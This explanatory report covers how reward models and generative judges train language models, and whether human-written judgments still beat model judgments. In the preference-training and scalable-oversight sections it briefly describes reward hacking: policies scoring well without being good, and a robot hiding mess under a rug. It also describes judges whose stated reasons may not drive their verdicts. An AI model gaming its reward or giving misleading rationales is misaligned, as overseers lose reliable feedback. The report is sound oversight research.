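# Why people may stop writing better judgments than AI models, and training models to judge from human preferences instead

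## What is a written judgment, and how is it used to train a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this first training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes one such model that was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of internet text. To turn such a model into a usable assistant, developers need to tell good answers from bad ones many thousands of times. People did most of this work at first. Language models now do much of it, some by writing judgments. A judgment here is a written assessment of one or more answers, with reasons and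 a decision.

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a school problem, which asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimeters and a base area of 16 square decimeters. Answer 1 states the formula (volume equals base area times height), puts in the numbers and gets 6. Answer 2 divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. A language model receives the question and both answers, and is told to pick the better one for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It writes that Answer 1 is a complete and logical solution and that Answer 2 "contains a calculation error", then gives the number 1 to indicate the better answer. The paper calls its judging model Con-J, short for "contrastive judgments".

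The reasons in such a text are called the rationale, and the final choice is called the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise writes a judgment J as a pair (r, v), where r is the text of the rationale and v is the verdict, which takes one of two values, one for each answer. A program usually extracts the verdict and ignores the rationale. In Con-J, for example, a simple pattern search finds the "1". A verdict therefore has the same effect whether the reasons behind it are good or poor.

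Three other kinds of text and data are easy to confuse with a judgment. A critique points out flaws in a single answer without comparing it to another. For example, "96 divided by 16 is 6, not 5" is a critique of Answer 2. A demonstration is an example of the desired output, written by a person for the model to imitate. For a model that solves geometry problems, it is a worked solution ending in 6, and for a model that judges solutions, it is an entire judgment, including the rationale. A preference label records only that somebody preferred Answer 1 to Answer 2, without giving reasons, so it is the same whether that person checked the arithmetic or just liked seeing a formula.

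### From preferences to a trained model

The standard way of training on preferences goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations (good answers to prompts). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Training a model to imitate examples is called supervised fine-tuning.

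The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. According to Lambert, each ranking covered between four and nine answers. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one preference label, so a single prompt could yield from six labels (for four answers) to 36 (for nine).

The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Its output serves as the reward in training another model, the policy, which produces the answers. In the last stage, the policy repeatedly writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The advantage of a reward model is that people compare a limited number of answers once, and the model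 can then score any number of new ones. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

The procedure worked well enough that others in the field based their own methods on it. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

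The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained hard enough against it will learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Lambert describes the usual safeguard, in which developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from that copy.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process. When a program can check the answer to a problem, developers increasingly skip the reward model and reward correct answers directly. Judges are most needed for work a program can't check, such as an essay or a piece of advice. A program can check the prism problem by comparing the final number with 6, so the problem is best read as a toy example in which the reader can see at once who is right.

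### How a choice becomes a score

Nobody in this process ever states a score. People only choose, and the reward model has to work back from choices to numbers. It does so with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The formula assumes that every answer has some hidden strength, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is a's strength divided by the two strengths added together. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, this becomes

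P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a scores 2 and b scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer a to b. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a reward model assigns the two prism answers scores of 5 and 1, which the formula converts to a 98% chance that a person picks the correct one.

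Training uses the formula to fit the scores to people's choices. For each preference label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. With scores of 2 for a and 1 for b, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The method can handle disagreement between people because the formula treats choices as noisy. If people split evenly on a pair, the loss for that pair is lowest when the two answers have equal scores.

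The usual design, called a scalar reward model, adds a small output layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Because the number comes with no explanation, a developer who sees the 5 and the 1 learns nothing about the division that went wrong.

### Why developers want words as well

A generative judge is a language model that writes its judgment in words, and a program then extracts the verdict. Papers also call it a "generative reward model" or "LLM-as-a-judge", and *RRC* (2026) treats it as one of the two mainstream types of reward model, alongside the scalar type. It can take the place of a scalar reward model in the training loop if its verdict is converted into a reward. In one method, which *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the judge writes an explanation and then the letter A or B, and the reward for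 answer A is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to writing "A". Alternatively, developers can use the verdicts as new preference labels and train the policy on those.

The simplest argument for written judgments is that people can check them. If a judgment marks Answer 2 down for a calculation error, anyone can verify this by dividing 96 by 16. Ye and colleagues connect this with bias. When most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, a scalar reward model tends to learn to reward length, and its scores don't reveal this. A written rationale might reveal it, but only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict, which training does not guarantee.

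A judge that writes its rationale first can also work through steps, such as a division, before it decides. *JURIST* (2026), which trains judges of computer code, argues that this helps in its field because assessing a program means considering its running time, its memory use, its behavior on unusual inputs and the soundness of its algorithm, which is a lot to compress into one immediate choice.

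The evidence for this second benefit is weaker than one might expect. When Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J that gave only the verdict, it picked the preferred answer on mathematics problems 84.1% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the version that wrote a rationale. They did not regard the difference as significant, and suggest that the judge had little to add because the answers already contained their working. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports Elo ratings, where a higher number means winning more head-to-head comparisons, for policies trained with rewards from four-billion-parameter judges. With judges trained for the task, policies peaked at 961 when the judge gave only its answer and at 803 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first produced better policies only with off-the-shelf judges, at least at this size.

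Specialists also disagree on whether generative judges are more accurate overall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they are more accurate than scalar models, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they do better on data unlike their training data. Lambert writes that they tend to do worse on benchmarks for reward models. Such results depend heavily on which models and test sets one compares, and the question looks open. The case for checkable reasons does not depend on the answer, since a developer might accept a slightly less accurate judge if they could see where it goes wrong.

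### Two ways to train a judge

Developers can instruct an existing model to judge without training it for the task. Lambert reproduces a well-known instruction that tells the model to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain itself briefly and then give its verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that such judges benefit from broad knowledge of the world but are prone to shortcuts based on style. Developers who want a better judge have to train it, and it can learn from two main sources.

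One is imitation, in which somebody writes good judgments and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like them, word by word. For the prism, the training example would be the full judgment, including the remark about the calculation error. A person can write it, but the writer has often been another model. Ye and colleagues point out that the builders of two earlier judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, got their training judgments by prompting GPT-4. That saves human labor, but it requires a model that already judges well.

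The other source is preference labels. A person says only that Answer 1 is better. The model writes its own judgments, and training favors those whose verdict agrees with the label. Con-J learns this way. *JURIST* applies a related idea to code. It rewards the judge for selecting correctly and gives it no labeled reasoning to copy.

A written judgment shows the model which reasons to give, while a label specifies only the choice. Sun and colleagues point out that if the training reward is the probability of reaching the correct verdict, two judges with the same probability earn the same reward, however different their rationales. A judgment that preferred Answer 1 "because it is longer" would do as well as one that found the error in the division. But labels are easier for people to supply. Many people who could not write a good assessment of a proof or a poem can still say which of two they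 prefer. Ye and colleagues argue that this will matter more as models improve, because people may not always be able to write examples better than the model's own. The rest of this report examines whether labels are good enough to replace written judgments, and on which tasks.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models on tasks whose results people find hard to evaluate. The term also covers the methods that researchers propose for solving it. A generative judge is one such method, because it can assess answers in place of a person and write its reasons for a person to inspect.

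## Why might people become unable to write better judgments than the model?

One reason Ye and colleagues give for training Con-J on preference labels is that people may run out of judgments worth imitating. The argument behind this has three premises:

1. A model that learns by imitation moves toward the quality of its examples.
2. On a growing share of tasks, the model's own judgments are at least as good as those of the people available to write examples.
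3. On those tasks, written examples stop improving the model and can make it worse.

If all this is true, a developer who wants a better judge for those tasks has to train it on something other than human-written judgments. The argument depends mostly on the claims about imitation and about how good the model already is, since the harm from written examples more or less follows from them.

### How the argument developed

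The oldest version of this argument is that people can judge the work well but lack the time to judge all of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The user could judge its work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every attempt the robot makes in training. Developers therefore use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

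Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made a different argument, based on ability. A person can evaluate an outcome just by looking at it, but to demonstrate a task they have to know roughly the best way to do it, including which early steps will help later. Leike and colleagues concluded that demonstrations typically don't lead to performance far above the human level. They wanted AI systems to be capable of something like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to turn a game in its favor. Human demonstrations wouldn't have taught that move, because no human would have recommended it.

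The meaning of "scalable oversight" shifted in the same direction. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with the 2016 definition, which mentions only that human oversight is limited.

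The statement closest to Con-J's comes from *LLAMA 2*, Meta's paper on training a family of chat models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, the researchers compared handwritten answers with their trained model's answers on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive. They shifted their effort to comparisons and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million. They argue that a model that learns from demonstrations is limited by the skill of the best annotators, but that people can still give useful feedback on answers better than any they could write themselves, much as someone who is no artist can criticize a painting.

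The evidence for this is thin. Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model matched the writers, and they don't test the cap with an experiment. The texts were chat answers, not judgments. Touvron and colleagues also praise reinforcement learning for saving time and money, which would be a reason to collect comparisons even if people could still write better answers.

Ye and colleagues applied the argument to judges. They write that training on high-quality instruction data becomes harder as models improve, because "humans may not always be able to write superior instructions". "Instructions" here means the examples used in instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, not the requests that users type. For a judge, those examples are judgments. Ye and colleagues cite no measurement for the claim, and their comparison with Auto-J and Prometheus 2 doesn't support it either,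 because both learned from GPT-4 and not from people.

### Four meanings of "harder to obtain"

Ye and colleagues add that preferences are much easier to obtain than high-quality instructions. But good judgments can be hard to obtain for reasons other than people's inability to write them.

The people available to write judgments may lack the skill. A contractor who can't follow a proof can't explain where it fails, however long they have. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental problem, because people can give poor feedback on hard cases even with perfect information and plenty of time. It classes mistakes from haste or carelessness as tractable. It also mentions that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots. If a contractor does this, the developer pays for a human judgment but gets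 one written by a model.

There may be only a few skilled writers, in which case a developer can buy some excellent judgments but perhaps not enough to train on. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this tradeoff for imitation in general: better examples help more, but examples from imperfect experts are consistently cheaper and easier to get, and the best examples are often not worth the investment.

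Each judgment may take a long time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation separately from the difficulty of evaluating complex work. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assessing every action of a very powerful model during training would be too expensive, even if people with AI assistance could assess any single action.

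Finally, an answer may involve more fields than any one person knows. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason together about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. Either one alone could judge only part of an answer.

A developer can address some of these problems by paying for more hours or by having the cryptographer and the lawyer work together. Money helps less when only a handful of people have the skill, and it doesn't help at all when nobody does. Only a lack of skill makes people unable to write better judgments. The other problems make good judgments expensive, which may be reason enough to use labels even when people could still write better judgments than the model.

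### An invented example

Suppose an answer has 10 equally serious flaws. The model's own judgment lists 7 of them, a typical contractor's lists 5, and a rare expert's lists 8. (These numbers are made up.) Suppose also that training the model to imitate example judgments brings it to their average quality.

Training on the contractors' judgments would then pull the model down from 7 to 5. The same judgments would have helped an earlier model that named only 3, so a pool of writers can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse. The expert's judgments would raise the model to 8, if there were enough of them. When a share s of the examples comes from experts and the rest from contractors, the average is

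5 + 3s,

which is above 7 only if s is more than two-thirds. A developer who adds 1,000 expert judgments to 9,000 from contractors gets an average of 5.3 and a worse judge. Using the 1,000 alone might work better. Touvron and colleagues report something similar for chat answers, where results improved notably after they set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used a smaller number of better ones.

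The count also doesn't show which flaws each person finds. Suppose the model names flaws 1 to 7. A contractor who names flaws 1 to 5 adds nothing, but one who names 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 adds two that the model missed. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It compares several AI models as teachers for agents that work through a computer's command line, and concludes that a student learns more from a teacher with unfamiliar patterns of behavior than from one whose behavior it can already approximate. If the same is true of human teachers, examples do lose their value once the model can produce similar ones, as the argument claims, but a writer who is worse than the model overall could still teach it something.

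### Can a model outdo the people it imitates?

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes imitation as a method that is not generally meant to produce better solutions than the expert's. However, a model can sometimes outperform every person it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this "transcendence" and demonstrates it in chess.

Researchers trained small language models on records of human games from the chess website Lichess, using only games by players up to a chosen rating for each model. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those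 players.

The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. After training, a model gives each possible move a probability, which is roughly the share of players who would make it. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it also reproduces the players' blunders in proportion. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best of its teachers. Suppose that k experts each contribute equally to the examples for every situation, and write R for the average reward that a player earns. A perfect imitator behaves like the average of the experts, so

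R(imitator) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k,

and an average is never higher than its highest member. This is the mathematical version of the claim that imitation pulls a model toward the quality of its examples.

But a developer can lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability toward the likeliest option. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the players. When weak players make different blunders, the vote filters them out. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions.

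The same thing could happen with the 10 flaws. Suppose 60% of contractors notice each of eight flaws, and 10% notice each of the other two. The average contractor still names 5 (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1). If the contractors decided on each flaw by majority vote, they would name 8, as many as the expert and more than the model. But if every contractor notices the same five easy flaws and none of the others, they would name only 5 by majority vote.

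The third chess model's training games had less varied moves, which may also explain its result. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes them. They stress that the effect comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

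Abreu and colleagues studied what happens when errors are not random. They invented a large set of facts, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Voting worked well when errors were independent, and a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Voting can fail when people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even though each knew at most 10% of the facts.

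This makes the lack of all-round experts seem less serious. Cryptographers could write judgments about cryptography and lawyers about law, and a model might learn to judge both. But combining facts from two experts in one answer was harder. The model scored 34% on questions that required this, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

It is unclear how much of this applies to judgments. A chess move is one choice from a short list, whereas a judgment is a long text, and choosing the most likely next word is not the same as holding a vote on each flaw. Contractors may also share blind spots, such as being impressed by a confident tone. If most of them do, adding more contractors would not help.

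### Editing instead of writing

People who write worse judgments than the model can also improve its judgments by editing them, as long as they notice something it missed. If the contractor who found flaws 8 and 9 wrote a judgment from scratch, they would give the model an example that names five flaws. If they edited the model's draft instead, they could add those two flaws to its seven, for a total of nine, which is more than the expert found.

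Bowman and colleagues provide some indirect support for this, though their participants were not editing judgments. They chose tasks that specialists could do but that the model and unaided non-specialists could not. Participants who could chat with the unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. But an editor who can't tell that a criticism in the draft is wrong will leave it in, and as the model improves, the editor has to read more correct text to find each remaining mistake.

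### Which people, and which model?

Ye and colleagues wrote only that people may "not always" be able to do better than the model, which is reasonable. The claim concerns a particular pool of writers and a particular task. If contractors work alone and share the same blind spots, and the model already finds whatever they would find, then training on their judgments won't improve it and may well make it worse. Specialists, mixed teams or editors might still improve it on the same task. Showing that people in general can't write better judgments would require ruling out all of these groups, which neither Ye and colleagues nor Touvron and colleagues try to do.

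Whether people can write better judgments than a model also depends on how capable the model is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects developers to use cheap judges that are typically weaker than the systems they oversee, and Con-J is fairly small, with about seven billion parameters. Many people could probably write better judgments than a small judge, but a larger model may be able to as well, probably at a lower price. A shortage of good human judgments therefore matters most for the strongest models, which have no better model to imitate.

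## Do models already write better judgments than people?

By 2024, a model had overtaken a typical pool of paid writers on at least one task, critiquing computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared critiques by OpenAI's contractors with critiques by CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. Critiques contain no verdict, so this isn't quite a test of judgments, though finding the faults is most of the work in judging code.

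### Reviewing code

The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Contractors from the same pool then saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7. Nobody rated their own critiques. Because raters could also miss bugs, the researchers showed them a description of a known bug in the code.

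Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 62.8% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors, and more than 80% of the time on bugs that people had inserted. Ordinary ChatGPT, with a suitable prompt and no special training, also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

The set of natural errors favors people because it contains only errors that a person had already caught, so it leaves out whatever people tend to miss. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, but they favor CriticGPT because most of its training data contained bugs of the same kind.

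McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they were worse, and give three reasons, in order of importance: contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (for example, of a particular Python library), and some of the inserted bugs were hard to find. The order matters because a developer could close part of the gap by paying for longer reviews, but that wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the library.

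The researchers also write that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". Their claim is only about the experienced contractors OpenAI employed. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the comparison probably understates how well today's models would do on the same code. The snippets were short, though, and none of the tasks involved a program spread over several files.

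### False alarms, and people as editors

The model's critiques contained far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' did. Training made these less common than in ChatGPT's critiques, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". In one of their examples, at least one of CriticGPT's warnings about a short encryption program describes a problem that doesn't exist.

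This is partly a side effect of thoroughness. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance with a search procedure that generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticized.

A larger c produces longer critiques, which include more of the real problems but also more invented ones. Nobody knows which value of c is best for training. Invented problems may lead a person to reject a correct answer, and a judge trained on critiques that contain them would presumably learn to invent problems too.

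In another part of the study, contractors edited critiques drafted by CriticGPT. They most often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's but had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The model alone did not match this combination at any value of c. Raters preferred the joint critiques to purely human ones 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for the model's own critiques, so editing made the critiques more accurate but not more appealing overall.

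The previous section's case for editing was that an editor could point out flaws the model had missed. These editors mainly removed false claims. That is still useful in a training example, and it is easier for the editor, who only has to check the claims already there.

### Flaws that people plant themselves

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a method the researchers call tampering, which avoids the reviewer's difficulty. A contractor edited an answer written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code and was supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then ranked their own description alongside three model-written critiques.

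The prism problem shows why this works. Someone who changes the 6 in the correct answer to a 5 can accurately write "96 divided by 16 is 6, not 5" without having to look for the error, because they made it. So people can write reliable judgments of flaws they inserted, even flaws they would have missed as reviewers.

Planting bugs in code also makes other people's ratings of critiques more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better, but they agreed considerably more when they had a description of a planted bug. Critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers suspect those disagreements were the reason.

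Contractors who planted a bug could reliably say that it was there, but they did not always write the best critique of it. They tended to rate their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, yet they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful than their own.

Tampering has limits that become more important as models improve. The errors people think to plant differ from the errors models make, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. The description covers only the planted bug, not any other fault in the original answer. The contractor also has to understand the answer well enough to break it subtly. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the errors instead, which might produce more realistic errors but would lose the advantage of a human author who knows what they changed.

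### Reviewing scientific papers

A review of a scientific paper is closer to a full judgment than a list of bugs is, and reviewers are supposed to be specialists. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, added one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of authors, reviewers and organizers. The system assessed matters such as correctness and significance in separate stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticized and revised its own draft. It cost less than a dollar per paper.

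The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about one review, with ratings from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead was for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and making wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Two years earlier, CriticGPT had also found more real faults than people did, but raised more false or minor ones.

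There are several reasons to discount the ratings. The survey was voluntary, and every AI review was labeled, so respondents knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and organizers did. The AI reviews also gave a rationale but no verdict, meaning no score or recommendation, and authors may rate a review more generously when it can't reject their paper. The human reviews were also not as good as they could have been, because the conference had needed a committee nearly three times as large as the year before.

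The committee members' answers seem more informative. Among these respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it changed their evaluation of the paper. If those impressions are right, the two kinds of review find different things, and a model could still learn from human reviews even if people on average prefer the model's.

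*ReviewerToo* (2025) tests a reviewing system that uses the openly available model gpt-oss-120b. On 1,963 submissions to another AI conference, the system's verdicts matched the decisions to accept or reject 81.8% of the time, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison probably favors the humans slightly, because their reviews helped determine those decisions. Another language model rated the system's reviews above the human average but below those of the strongest experts. The system was good at checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker at assessing whether a method was new or a theoretical contribution mattered.

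### Models in place of expert annotators

Many more studies ignore the reasons and measure only whether a model chooses the same label as an expert. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice items from finance, law and biomedicine, along with the guidelines the original experts had used. The four models that answered without extended reasoning averaged between 64.2% and 68.7% accuracy. Their results varied widely by dataset, with a highest score of 47.0% on one of the two legal datasets and 86.5% on the other. Asking these models to reason step by step lowered their averages slightly.

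The study can't show how much better than 68% accuracy a person would do, because it treats the experts' agreed label as correct. The experts therefore score 100% by definition, though a single expert working alone would sometimes disagree with that label.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. They set aside one human annotator at a time, call that person j, and ask whether the model or j comes closer to the remaining annotators. For each j they calculate

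- ρ(model), the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as j does, and
- ρ(j), the share on which j matches the others at least as well as the model does.

The model beats annotator j if ρ(model) is larger than ρ(j) − ε by a statistically significant margin, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. Subtracting ε allows for the fact that people cost more than the model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.

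With that allowance, a model can win against an expert who is the better annotator. For example, an expert with ρ(j) = 0.85 can lose to a model with 0.70, because 0.70 is more than 0.85 − 0.2. Passing therefore means that a model is good enough to be worth its lower price, but not necessarily better than the expert.

With this allowance, at least one of the models, which dated from 2024, passed on nine of the ten datasets when given the right prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts do exactly the work of a judge by comparing two conversations between a user and different language models. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to pass when people disagree that much, so the failure may be due as much to the experts' disagreements as to the model's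 mistakes.

Performance also varied within a single task. Models annotated the colors of skin lesions in photographs well but their shapes badly. When judging the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects. Whether models can replace experts "in medicine" is therefore too broad a question.

### When experts write the criteria

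An expert can contribute to a judgment without writing it, by writing a rubric (a list of criteria for answers to a particular request) for a model to apply. The model can use a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer needs to grade any number of answers to that request, whereas a written judgment of two answers covers only those two.

Models can also write rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline method in which the judge reads only the user's request, outlines what a strong answer should cover and how an answer might fail, and turns this outline into four to seven questions. The judge then uses the questions to compare the answers.

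Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much worse model-written rubrics are than human ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. The same judge model then chose between the answers using either its own rubric or the human one. Specialized judges reached about 58% accuracy with their own rubrics, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better with human rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27%. Spending more computation on the models' rubrics brought rapidly diminishing returns.

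The model-written rubrics mostly lacked requirements that the user had not spelled out. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for somebody's grandparents should avoid jargon. Models were good at checking such requirements once somebody had written them down. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features like format and length, and can be worse than having no rubric.

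The researchers deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges, such as those in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly. The 27% therefore doesn't measure how far models trail people on ordinary requests. The judges also included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which are not the strongest models available. Still, every judge judged the same pairs under both conditions, so the human rubrics clearly contained something the judges had failed to supply themselves.

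*RubricRAG* (2026) finds a similar advantage for human rubrics in medicine, using a test set called HealthBench. Showing a model existing rubrics for similar questions improved the rubrics it wrote, but they were still worse than the human ones. The paper also mentions that answers written by physicians don't always satisfy HealthBench's reference rubrics. Knowing what a good answer requires seems partly separate from being able to write one, so experts may still be able to write useful criteria for answers better than their own.

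### Is the expert's text really better?

The studies so far mostly concern faults that somebody can check, but the quality of prose is harder to check. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper led by researchers at Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from well-written scientific papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 which version was better. The judges preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version won every time.

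Li and colleagues treated this as a failure of the judges and fixed it by tuning the instructions for writing rubrics. In each round, another model received the score difference between the human and model texts and revised the instructions to raise the human text's relative score. On papers not used in the tuning, the human text went from 4.2 points behind on a 10-point scale to as much as 2.76 points ahead. The first rubrics had rewarded coverage, so a model could win by summarizing the whole paper in its introduction. The tuned rubrics gave credit for choosing what to include and no longer penalized authors for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere.

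But the procedure searches for criteria under which the human text wins, so finding some doesn't show that the human text is better. The researchers also didn't have people compare the original sections with the models' versions blind. And although the experiment's premise is that models have poor taste in writing, the researchers used a model to choose the expert texts for tuning. They had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rate the writing quality of 400 papers and took the top 13.

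Some of the other evidence is better. Under the tuned rubrics, human authors led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers rated as high-quality writing and by only 0.37 on those rated low, as one would expect if the rubrics track quality and not just signs of human authorship. Li and colleagues don't say who or what sorted the papers into these groups. For fiction, they used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, and for encyclopedia writing they used Wikipedia articles that had passed an editorial review, so people had vouched for those texts. They also trained a smaller model with the tuned rubrics and, in a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, preferred it to the untrained version 16 times to 2. That suggests the rubrics reward something expert readers value, although the test is small, was run by the method's inventors, and compares two models with each other.

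If the expert texts are better, strong models from 2026 would be misjudging prose most of the time and writing reasons to defend their wrong verdicts. Experts would also have provided the correction by writing well, without writing any judgments. If the expert texts are not better, the tuned rubrics teach judges to prefer a human style.

Another experiment in the paper tests written advice more directly. An AI agent built sets of test problems for other AI systems, where harder problems are better as long as they are valid. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the set the agent built alone, but 65.9 and 84.4 on two sets for which a researcher wrote a detailed specification and chose the sources. In a third case, the researchers split a run after five rounds, and the branch that received a person's comments ended with harder problems than the branch that continued alone. Each setting had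 only one run of ten problems, and the specifications came with source material as well as advice. Even so, the agent was a recent model, and it did better work with an expert's written guidance.

### Results by type of task

Models are better than typical contractors at finding checkable faults in short programs, and they are probably better than the average conference reviewer at finding technical errors in papers. On these tasks, the worry behind Con-J looks justified for writers a developer can easily hire. New critiques from these writers would mostly teach a model to notice less. Their edits could still teach it to make fewer false claims, and the bugs they plant give it errors that are known to be real.

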